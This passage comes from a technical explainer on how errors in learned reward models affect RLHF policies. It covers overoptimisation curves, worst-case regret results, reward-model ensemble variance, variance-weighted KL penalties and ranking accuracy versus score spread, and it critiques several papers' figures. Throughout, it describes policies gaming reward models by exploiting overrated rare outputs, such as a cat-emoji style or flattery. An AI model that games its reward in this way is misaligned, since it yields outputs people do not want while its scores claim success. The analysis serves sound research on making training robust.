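The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. The paper's tests suggest that current reward models are not heavy-tailed. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama model looked roughly normal. The researchers then used an adversarial search to find token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13, yet its average score would rise by only about 0.03. The researchers could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, and they measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. Still, they concluded that when true reward falls in practice, the more likely cause is dependence between error and quality.

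### From the rated outputs to the policy's own

The noise is probably unequal, because raters see only some kinds of output. Most rated outputs come from the starting policy or something close to it, and training then moves the policy towards outputs that raters saw rarely or never. The reward model's scores for these outputs are based on few ratings, so the errors can be larger, and training makes the policy produce more of whichever unfamiliar outputs the model happens to overrate.

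A test on data like the training data can miss the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless case in which a fitted model is accurate, stable and calibrated on randomly assigned treatments. The true outcome peaks at a treatment level t₀ and is zero at the maximum level, 1, but the fitted model recommends the maximum. When t₀ = 0.9, it predicts that the maximum will achieve 95% of the best possible outcome.

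Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low test error guarantees a good policy. They measure regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst, and error as a fraction of the true reward's range. They call a data distribution safe if every reward model whose average error on it is below some tolerance δ leads to a policy with regret below a limit L.

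Any data distribution that includes every possible output is safe if the reward model's average error, δ, is small enough, but how small depends on the rarest output. If that output makes up a share p of the data and the regret limit is L, the guarantee requires δ to be below L × p/√2 at best. This threshold provably cannot be improved by more than a factor of √2. For a regret limit of 0.1 and an output that makes up one millionth of the data, the average error has to be below 0.00000007, which no developer could verify with a realistic test set.

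Fluri and colleagues prove that, for any fixed tolerance δ, the guarantee fails if some bad policy uses only outputs that make up less than δ of the data. A reward model can then be right about everything else and badly wrong about those outputs. If there are at least 1/δ bad policies that have no outputs in common, no data distribution is safe. With a tolerance of 1%, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot whose raters see many harmful answers in ordinary prose but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. The reward model could score that style highly with hardly any effect on its test error.

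A KL penalty helps, but it does not guarantee low regret. With the penalty, full coverage and a small enough test error, the trained policy has lower regret than the starting policy, unless the starting policy was already optimal for the penalised objective. But for any fixed test error, the trained policy can still have high regret if, for each prompt, the starting policy assigns a low enough probability to some bad answer.

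The loss can come from a rare, overrated answer, as in Dandapanthula and colleagues' example. Suppose a bad answer has starting probability p and all the other answers have the same score. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the optimal policy gives the bad answer half of the time once its score is λ × ln(1/p) higher than the others. When λ = 0.1 and p is one in a million, this requires an overestimate of about 1.4, which adds only 0.0000014 to the average error on the starting policy's outputs. A hard limit on the KL divergence restricts the damage more directly, since with a limit of 1 the policy could give that answer at most about 10% of the time.

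These are worst-case results. A distribution is unsafe if even one possible reward model has the wrong errors, even if fitting is unlikely to produce that model. Lukas Fluri therefore calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods are not ready for high-stakes use. They show that a low average test error alone does not guarantee a good policy, but they do not show how often ordinary training fails.

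### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the reference reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, using either best-of-n or PPO, usually without a KL penalty.

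In nearly every case, the reference reward rose and then fell while the fitted reward model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves describe the change in reference reward:

best-of-n: d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-n formula, reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Under the reinforcement-learning formula, reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near the starting point, where its slope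 is infinite.

The α term grows in proportion to √K, as the gain does in the Gaussian case. Noise alone would reduce α and leave β at zero. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to outputs unlike the reward model's training data, for example when the model keeps scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. This is an interpretation, and noise that is larger for poor outputs could also make reward fall.

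Larger reward models did better. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly with the number of parameters, while for reinforcement learning α stayed about the same and β fell. More data also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four times as much data improved the results substantially, but four passes through the same data did not improve them.

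Two of Gao and colleagues' findings about training were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its reference reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early, since policies trained with and without the penalty had the same reference reward at a given KL divergence. They warned that this second result might depend heavily on the training settings.

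KL divergence was also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same improvement, although the two methods looked more alike in plots of the reference reward against the reward model's score.

### Later evidence

With GPT-4's preferences as the reference, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. The curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not remove the decline. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), concludes that overoptimisation persists across reinforcement learning, direct preference optimisation and best-of-n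 selection.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four ways true reward can change as n increases in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's theorem that the curve of true reward against n turns at most once for any bounded true reward is too general, because the curve can turn repeatedly if the average true reward goes up and down several times as the score increases. The theorem holds when the average true reward turns at most once as the score increases, which covers the pattern that Gao and colleagues found.

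Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence allowed. The logarithm comes from the same arithmetic as the optimizer's curse. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and in their model the policy knows nothing about any others. The best of N normally distributed rewards exceeds the average by about √(2 ln N) standard deviations, so even perfect knowledge of the rated answers gives a gain that grows very slowly with M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this ceiling by about a quarter. The KL divergence worth allowing also grows only with the logarithm of the data.

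To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reference reward model and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each fitted model, they found the highest reference reward that best-of-n could reach with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for √M. But ln M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when the labels were noisy. Slow growth is well supported for that model, but the exact formula is less certain. The study selected or reweighted the starting policy's answers, and did not train a policy or test human preferences.

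None of these experiments separates random error from bias. A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, which Lambert describes, comes closer. They split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted one reward model to each half, and trained a policy against the first. Both models' scores rose initially, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer came with gains in the second's.

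Lambert uses this result to illustrate overoptimisation, in which the measure itself is wrong. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new data of the same kind. The split-half experiment fits overfitting better. The two reward models learned from the same kind of ratings, so they should share most of their biases, and a gain in only the first model's score probably comes from that model's random error. The second model's scores can't reveal the shared biases, so the policy's true reward may have stopped improving earlier than those scores suggested.

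## How much reward models and their policies differ between training runs

Bai and colleagues fitted two reward models to halves of one dataset, and eventually a policy's score was rising under one model but not the other. Fitting several reward models and comparing their scores shows how far they usually differ. Comparing the policies trained against them is harder, because two policies trained against the same reward model also differ.

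### Ten scoring layers on one frozen model

*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) compared ten identically configured reward models trained on the same 50,000 or so preference pairs. The models scored the preferred answers in four sets of benchmark questions. The variance of the ten scores for each answer ranged from 3 to 14 and averaged more than 4 in every set, so a typical standard deviation was about 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raising one answer's score by 2 points turns a predicted 50% preference for it into 88%.

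The reward gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one also varied from model to model, so the models differed by more than a constant offset.

The ten models shared most of their parts, although both this paper and its successor describe them as independently trained. The researchers first trained one Gemma model of 2 billion parameters with a scoring layer on top. They then froze the model, attached nine more scoring layers of 2,048 weights each, and trained all ten layers together on the same batches. The layers differed only in their random starting weights and in the first layer's earlier training.

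*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses the same ten layers and reports their training settings. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and 2,060 steps, each weight could move by roughly 0.01 to 0.02, which is about the size of the random starting weights that common software gives a layer this wide. Fitting a linear layer to comparisons is a form of logistic regression, so longer training would have made the ten layers more alike wherever the data determine the answer. Much of the measured variance may therefore come from the starting weights, and the figures could overstate the variance of fully trained reward models. They also leave out any differences due to new ratings, new raters or a separately trained base model.

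### Disagreement grows when a policy looks for it

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained five preference models separately. Each takes two answers and gives the probability that one is better. All five started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but each had its own seed and about 10,000 comparisons on prompts not used to train the others. A larger language model labeled the comparisons in place of human raters.

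On new prompts, each model's predictions matched the labels between 74.1% and 75.2% of the time. The variance of the five models' probabilities averaged 0.0067, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. This can't be compared with the figures of 3 to 14 above, which describe scores, not probabilities. The models' predictions were close on most comparisons and far apart on a few. Their average prediction matched the label 92.0% of the time in the tenth of comparisons where they were closest, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they were furthest apart.

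Averaging the five models raised accuracy only to 75.7%. Averaging five models removes four fifths of the variance from independent errors, so most of the mistakes probably had another cause, such as a bias shared by all five or noise in the labels.

Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies to search for disagreement through a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The Leader writes an answer and is rewarded more when the five models agree about the resulting comparison. The Follower sees that answer, writes an alternative, and is rewarded more when they disagree. On 2,500 new prompts, the trained pair produced comparisons with a mean variance of 0.0139, against 0.0051 for the same policies before training. In standard deviations, this is a rise from about 7 percentage points to 12. Extreme disagreement increased more sharply, with 11.2% of the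 trained pair's comparisons exceeding the threshold for the top 1% of the untrained pair's.

However, the ensemble made fewer mistakes overall on the trained pair. Its average prediction contradicted the label on 19.4% of the trained pair's comparisons and 34.3% of the untrained pair's. The rate rose to 29.7% on the trained pair's comparisons that the models disagreed on most. Disagreement therefore helped to locate errors within one pair's outputs, but it was a poor guide to which pair's outputs the models judged more accurately.

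*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models disagree more as a policy trains against one of them, even though ordinary training does not reward disagreement. It also found that reward models from different pretraining runs disagree most.

### A penalty weighted by variance

Banerjee and colleagues use a simulation with three options to show how noisy scores can harm a policy. The starting policy picks each option equally often and earns 1.48 on average. The worst option also has the noisiest score. The researchers drew 1,000 sets of scores with unbiased, normally distributed errors, and derived a policy from each set. Policies based on the scores alone did worse than the starting policy 39% of the time. For policies that also took account of how noisy each score was, the risk was 0.15%. (No count out of 1,000 can equal 0.15%, so this figure presumably comes from a formula.)

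The paper also proves that using the variances never increases the risk of ending up with a policy worse than the starting one, provided that the changes to the policy are small and the errors are independent and normal. The proof omits the constraint that the probabilities add up to one, but the same argument works once this is included. A more serious limitation is that the developer has to know the variances.

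For language models, they replace the usual KL penalty with one that multiplies each output's term by the variance of its score, σ²(y):

expected r̂ − β × E[σ²(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

The product βσ²(y) takes the place of λ but varies between outputs. According to the paper, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(r̂/(βσ²)) and then rescales. That can't be right, because the policy would then depend on the arbitrary zero point of the scores. For example, two equally likely outputs might have equal scores, with βσ² = 1 for one and βσ² = 2 for the other. The formula leaves them equally likely if both scores are 0, but makes the less noisy output about 148 times as likely if both are 10.

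The correct solution to this objective is

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp((r̂(y) − c)/(βσ²(y)) − 1)

where c is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding 10 to every score now adds 10 to c and changes nothing else. An output gains probability only if its score exceeds c by more than βσ²(y), so an output with a noisy score needs a higher one.

The weighting helps only if some scores are noisier than others. If every score were equally noisy, the new penalty would be an ordinary KL penalty. When Banerjee and colleagues simulated error variances between 3 and 100, the variance in true reward was 16 times as high for ordinary policies as for weighted ones. With error variances between 3 and 10, it was 1.5 times as high.

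### Eighty runs without a new reward model

In each of the main experiment's seven settings, the researchers trained 80 policies with ordinary PPO and 80 with the weighted penalty. In one setting, GPT-2 learned from the average score of the ten layers described above, and a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters served as the reference reward. In the other six, Mistral-7B or a small Qwen model learned from a language model's judgement of how pleasing a text was. The judge gave a range within 1 to 100, wider for texts that people would disagree about more. Training used a random number from that range as the reward, and the midpoint served as the reference reward.

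"Risk" in the table is the share of trained policies that earned less reference reward than the starting policy.

| Policy and source of reward | Variance, ordinary | Variance, weighted | Mean, ordinary | Mean, weighted | Risk, ordinary | Risk, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ten layers | 0.076 | 0.012 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 29.21 | 29.25 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
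| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 33.09 | 33.06 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 45.97 | 45.98 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 28.37 | 28.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 32.12 | 32.13 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 46.01 | 46.00 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The weighted penalty reduced the variance in every setting and hardly changed the means. For GPT-2, the narrower spread is enough to explain the lower risk. A normal distribution with the ordinary policies' mean and variance has 29% of its area below 0.16, compared with 5% for one with the weighted policies' mean and variance.

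The paper reports that risk fell significantly in all seven settings, but three of its p-values don't match its risk figures. With 80 runs per method, a drop from 0.48 to 0.41 gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.19, not the reported 0.028. The two drops from 0.29 to 0.24 each give a p-value of about 0.24, not the reported 0.038 and 0.042. The other four p-values match the risk figures.

According to the algorithms in the paper's appendix, all 160 GPT-2 policies learned from the same fixed average of the same ten layers, with no refitting of the reward model between runs. Their spread therefore measures ordinary training noise, such as which replies the policy happened to draw, plus some evaluation noise from sampling only one reply per prompt. The other six settings add noise to the reward, but training drew a new random number each time it scored a reply, so the errors largely average out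 over a run. In the three-option simulation, by contrast, each policy depended on a single noisy set of scores. The training runs therefore show that the weighted penalty made training more repeatable, but they do not test whether it protects against a badly fitted reward model.

Another problem with the Qwen results is that the paper lists a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ for them. Unless that is a misprint, training would have left the policies almost unchanged.

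Banerjee and Gopalan had come closer to the right experiment a year earlier. They trained GPT-2 with the weighted penalty four times against each of the ten layers, which gave 40 policies whose reward models did differ. These policies had a mean reference reward of 0.22 and a variance of 0.012, compared with 0.34 and 0.06 for policies from ordinary PPO. Untrained GPT-2 scored 0.19. But the paper gives only pooled figures, so we can't tell how much of the variance came from the layers and how much from training.

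In that experiment the weighted penalty also lost most of the gain. If the results followed a bell curve, about 39% of the weighted policies and 27% of the ordinary ones would have scored below 0.19, so the cautious weighted method would have been riskier by the 2025 paper's risk measure.

### New policies trained on an old reward model

Reward models can differ in ways that do not show up in the policy trained alongside them. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy and a reward model together, collecting new comparisons as the policy improved. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a second policy from scratch. A known reward function generated the comparisons and scored both policies.

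In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, keeping the total at 2,000 comparisons. Longer training improved the first policy but made the second one worse. The researchers suggest that a good first policy produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons that could guide a policy that is just starting to learn. The clips from one of the longest runs were indeed concentrated at high rewards. In a small grid world, however, longer training did not make the second policy worse.

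Another grid world had two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy spent most of its time there, so the reward model learned little about the outer room. Over 20 seeds, some of the second policies did much better than the first, and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. The networks had assigned spuriously high rewards to places in the outer room, and these places differed from one fitting to the next. When the researchers averaged five networks, the second policy always did at least as well as the first.

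This grid world gives unusually direct evidence about the effect of refitting. The researchers calculated the second policy exactly instead of training it, so all the differences between second policies came from the learned rewards rather than from training noise at that stage. Those rewards depended partly on which clips the first policy happened to supply. Fine-tuning a language model is a milder test, since the policy starts close to outputs that raters have seen and a KL penalty usually keeps it there.

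The HalfCheetah experiment had ten reward-learning runs for each setting and five new policies for each run. That is enough to estimate how much of the variation came from the learned reward, but the paper reports only averages and confidence bands over all 50 policies.

### Crossing reward models with policy seeds

To separate the two sources, a developer can fit several reward models and train a policy for every combination of reward model and seed. The invented example here has four reward models, each fitted to new ratings, and three policy seeds. Each entry is the percentage of people whom one of the twelve policies satisfies.

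| Invented data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 71 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| Reward model B | 59 | 66 | 64 | 63 |
| Reward model C | 74 | 81 | 76 | 77 |
| Reward model D | 68 | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| Mean | 68 | 72 | 70 | 70 |

The standard analysis treats each result as a sum:

result = overall mean + reward-model effect + seed effect + remainder

The row means differ from 70 by 1, −7, 7 and −1, and the squares of these differences add up to 100. Multiplying this sum by 3 (the number of results in each row) and dividing by 3 (one less than the number of reward models) gives a mean square of 100. The column means differ from 70 by −2, 2 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 8, so the mean square is (4 × 8)/2 = 16. After subtracting the row and column effects, the squares of the twelve remainders add up to 24, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) =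 6 gives a mean square of 4.

Part of the difference between row means is only the remainder showing through, so it has to come off:

- reward models: (100 − 4)/3 = 32
- seeds: (16 − 4)/4 = 3
- remainder: 4

The total policy variance is 39, a standard deviation of 6.2 percentage points, and reward models account for 82% of it. A developer who kept one reward model and repeated only the policy training would see an average variance of 3 + 4 = 7, a standard deviation of 2.6 points, and would greatly overestimate the procedure's reliability. The GPT-2 experiment with 80 runs per method measures this smaller kind of variation.

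The remainder includes chance and any tendency for a seed to work better with one reward model than another. The seed effect may be small, because two runs with the same seed can see the same prompts in the same order, but their replies soon diverge if their reward models differ. If the effect is small, a developer would lose little by using new seeds for every reward model.

With R reward models and S seeds, the variance of the overall mean is

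32/R + 3/S + 4/(R × S)

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a similar formula to plan experiments on game-playing agents, with grid-world maps in place of reward models. In the invented example, the average over twelve seeds on one reward model has a variance of 32.6. The variance falls to 9.3 with four reward models and the same three seeds on each, and to 39/12, or 3.3, with twelve reward models and a different seed for each. The last design best estimates the method's average performance, but it cannot separate the sources of variance.

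Detecting small improvements takes many runs in any case. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, it takes about 16 seeds per method to detect a gain of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. These numbers match the usual sample-size formula when the standard deviation between runs is 5 points. With the invented example's standard deviation of 6.2 points, detecting a 2-point gain would take about 154 runs per method, each with a newly fitted reward model. Testing both methods on the same reward models and seeds would reduce the number of runs needed, because effects that help or hurt both methods equally cancel out.

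The estimate of 32 is very uncertain because it rests on only four reward models. A rough 95% interval runs from 9 to 460, and adding seeds would barely narrow it.

### Experiments close to this design

Among recent studies, the five-by-five experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closest. The choice of reward function explained almost all of the variance on their key-and-door task, and an estimated 50% on a harder task in a corridor, 19% for a robot arm and 7% for a hopping robot. The intervals for the last three estimates run from zero to 90%, 70% and 63%, so the experiment can't establish how the tasks compare.

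They had first tried a method that took less compute, training ten seeds on one reward function, then ten reward functions with one seed, and comparing each variance with the total. For the arm and the hopping robot, the variance between seeds was 276% and 440% of the total. A single row can give a misleading estimate. In the invented table, the variance between seeds is 1 for reward model A and 13 for reward model B, while the average over all four rows is 7.

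*WATERFALL* (2026) had a language model write ten reward functions for each task and trained policies on each function with five or ten seeds. It kept the seed for writing rewards separate from the seeds for training, as a crossed design requires. It then averaged each reward function's learning curves over the training seeds. These averages help in choosing among the ten functions, but they do not separate the variance due to the reward function from the variance due to the training seed.

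In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) compared two rewards for training a language model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. One rewarded correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning. The trained policies scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a measure of accuracy, against 0.536 before training. Repeating the training with new seeds produced differences at least this large, so they treat the three scores as indistinguishable. They warn that with only one run per reward, seed variance can look like an effect of the reward.

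All three studies use fixed rules or written code as rewards. McKinney and colleagues, and Banerjee and Gopalan, used rewards learned from comparisons and trained several policies on each, but did not publish a breakdown of the variance. So none of the five studies reports the share of policy variance that comes from refitting a reward model to new human ratings, which a developer would want to know.

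At a small scale, the experiment would not take much more computing time than those already done. Banerjee and colleagues needed 51 hours on four graphics processors to train their full reward model, and just under 4 hours for each GPT-2 policy. Training ten reward models separately, with five ordinary PPO runs for each, would take about 700 hours on that machine. Their 160 GPT-2 runs and single set of ten layers took about 680 hours.

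## Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

Most developers can't afford to train dozens of policies to find out which reward model works best, so they usually compare reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of output pairs that a model puts in the order people prefer. If raters prefer the fuller answer about the jumper to the short one, a reward model that scores them 1.2 and 0.4 ranks the pair correctly, and so does one that scores them 0.81 and 0.80.

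Accuracy is popular because it is easy to measure. It requires labelled pairs but no true rewards, and since only the order of the scores matters, developers can compare reward models that use different scales. Public benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that, for most prompts, requires a reward model to give its highest score to the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%.

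Reward models with equal accuracy can still disagree widely on particular comparisons, as Formenti and colleagues' five models did.

### What the argument for accuracy assumes

Training raises the score, so it seems obvious that a score which agrees with people more often will produce a policy that people like more. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The labels put outputs in order of true reward.
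2. The labelled pairs resemble the outputs that the reward model will score during training.
3. Only the order of the scores matters, not the size of the gaps.
4. One mistake does about as much harm as another.

Biased ratings undermine the premise about labels. If raters like flattery, a reward model becomes more accurate at predicting their ratings by learning to score flattery highly. The other premises can fail even when every label is right.

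Best-of-n selection depends only on how the reward model orders the replies, so a model that ranks every pair correctly always picks the best reply. Even here, though, some ranking mistakes do more harm than others. Sixteen replies form 120 pairs. If a reward model puts the worst reply first and orders the other fifteen correctly, it gets 105 pairs right, an accuracy of 87.5%, but the user sees the worst reply. A model that puts the best reply first and orders the rest at random gets the best reply to the user with an average accuracy of only about 56%.

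### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

An experiment by Razin and colleagues bears on both the choice of pairs and the size of the gaps. Their policy was a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a separate reward model supplied the reference reward. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by that reference. Each used pairs of the policy's own outputs for a different share of the prompts, and pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, for the rest. A sixth reward model was the reference with its scores squeezed together, which preserved every ranking. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before measuring the score spread, the variance of the scores over the starting policy's outputs.

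| Reward used in training | Score spread | Accuracy on policy's outputs | Accuracy on dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to policy's outputs only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy's outputs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy's outputs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy's outputs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Fitted to dataset only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed reference | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
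| Reference reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy on the dataset's outputs and accuracy on the policy's outputs rank the five fitted models in nearly opposite orders. A benchmark made from the dataset's outputs would score the last model 13 percentage points above the first, although the last model is the least accurate on the outputs the policy produces. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation.

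The mismatch also arises when developers download someone else's reward model. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a policy from the Tulu 3 family with PPO. Some of the reward models with high benchmark scores came from Llama Instruct, a separate line of models that shares an ancestor with Tulu, and these often failed to improve the policy at all. Results were also worse when a reward model was trained on a different mix of prompts from the one used in PPO. The gap for the Llama Instruct reward models remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the KL penalty.

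Even an accuracy measured on the right outputs goes out of date as training changes the policy, as Liu and colleagues point out.

### Why a small score spread slows training

Recall that in the simplest kind of policy, each output's parameter changes at the rate π(y) × (score of y − average score). If all the likely outputs have nearly the same score, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. For unlikely outputs, π(y) is close to zero. Nothing moves much, and the objective is nearly flat around the starting policy. The squared length of the gradient is

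Σ π(y)² (r̂(y) − average)² ≤ Σ π(y) (r̂(y) − average)²

and the right-hand side is the score spread.

Suppose a reward model scores the short jumper answer 0.50, the fuller one 0.51 and the bleach answer 0.49, and uses the rest of its 0-to-1 range for replies the policy almost never gives. It ranks everything correctly, but the fuller answer's parameter rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.009 = 0.0027, compared with 0.27 under the original scores of 1, 2 and 0.

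Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for language models that write one token at a time. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average score spread)^(−1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts. Making the spread eight times smaller therefore doubles this minimum time. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the score. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove it, since the gradient might grow quickly once training began. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, which prevents this. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps, and since it gives only a minimum time, a large spread does not guarantee fast progress.

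They also prove that a reward model can rank almost every pair of outputs incorrectly and still train a policy quickly. This happens when it scores one good output much higher than all the others and the starting policy produces that output often enough.

### Score spread and reward-model variance

Score spread is different from reward-model variance. The reward model with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.49 might give exactly these scores every time a developer refits it. It would then have no reward-model variance, but a policy would still learn slowly from it.

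Random error can even increase the spread. If the errors in one fitting are unrelated to quality, their variance over the outputs adds to the variance of the true reward. This extra spread does not help the policy on average. In the simple case with one parameter per output and no KL penalty, the true reward initially rises at the rate

Σ π(y)² (r̂(y) − average r̂) (r*(y) − average r*)

and random errors contribute zero to this sum when averaged over fittings. They make the score rise faster without making the true reward rise faster. A developer who picked the reward model with the largest spread might therefore be picking the noisiest one.

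### When a fitted reward beat the reference

Razin and colleagues trained the Pythia policy three times against each reward in the table, for six passes through the prompts. After one pass, the gain in reference reward across the six reward models had a correlation of 0.83 with score spread, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's outputs. The best predictor was the average of the spread and the combined accuracy, with a correlation of 0.94.

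Training on the squeezed reference raised the reference reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a fitted reward model even raised the reference reward faster than training on the reference reward itself. The reference has a smaller spread than any of the five fitted models. Training on the reference did better later, because gains under the fitted models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed. Policies trained on more accurate reward models also usually reached a given reference reward with a smaller KL divergence.

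The negative correlations are weak evidence against accuracy. They come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers built to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly. The researchers also note that the sign can differ for other sets of reward models. Among the five fitted models, accuracy on the policy's own outputs and score spread increase together, so we can't tell from them which one mattered. The squeezed reference is better evidence because it ranks outputs the same way as the reference and differs only in the gaps between scores.

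A second experiment used four public reward models and several starting policies. No reward model was best for every policy. The one with the lowest score on the original RewardBench (65.4, compared with 90.9 for the highest) had the largest spread for every policy. Training against it produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for the reference reward to rise with it.

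### Whether rescaling the scores helps

In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues tried to fix a small spread by multiplying every score by a constant, but the pattern did not change. Training estimates the gradient from a limited sample of replies. When the true gradient is tiny, most of the estimate can be noise, and the multiplication amplifies that noise too.

The GRPO algorithm rescales scores automatically. For each prompt, it draws a group of replies, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in the resulting update is inversely proportional to the spread of the group's scores, so prompts with a small spread get the noisiest updates.

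Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies errors in the reward model. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 on each of two prompts, while the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on the first prompt and 0.05 on the second. After the division, both prompts have the same influence on training, but error accounts for 4% of the variance on the first (0.04/1.04) and 94% on the second (0.04/0.0425). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument and tests it with a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of the policy's outputs.

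*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the spread of the rewards as a way to adapt the step size to each question. Its analysis covers rewards that mark an answer right or wrong, where the spread depends only on how often the policy succeeds. Learned rewards contain errors, so this defence does not directly apply to them.

### Mistakes that help and mistakes that hurt

Ranking accuracy gives every wrongly ordered pair the same weight. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors by their effect on policy-gradient training, and find that some are harmless and a few are helpful.

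Reward model errors help when they underrate a mediocre answer and so keep the policy from settling on it. Shang and colleagues simulated this with an excellent answer whose true reward was 1, a mediocre one with 0.8, and useless ones with −1. With correct scores, the policy got stuck on the mediocre answer for a time. Once it gave that answer almost every time, the average reward was close to 0.8, so the excellent answer's parameter rose at only 0.2 times that answer's tiny probability. The delay was longer when the excellent answer started out less likely. When the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the same score as the useless ones, the policy moved straight to the excellent answer.

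An error is usually harmless if the wrongly scored output still scores below the policy's starting average, because training makes such outputs less likely anyway. The exception is an error that puts the best answer below that average. An error can do harm by giving a bad answer the top score. It can also do harm by giving a bad answer a middling score, because the policy can get stuck on that answer even though an excellent one scores higher.

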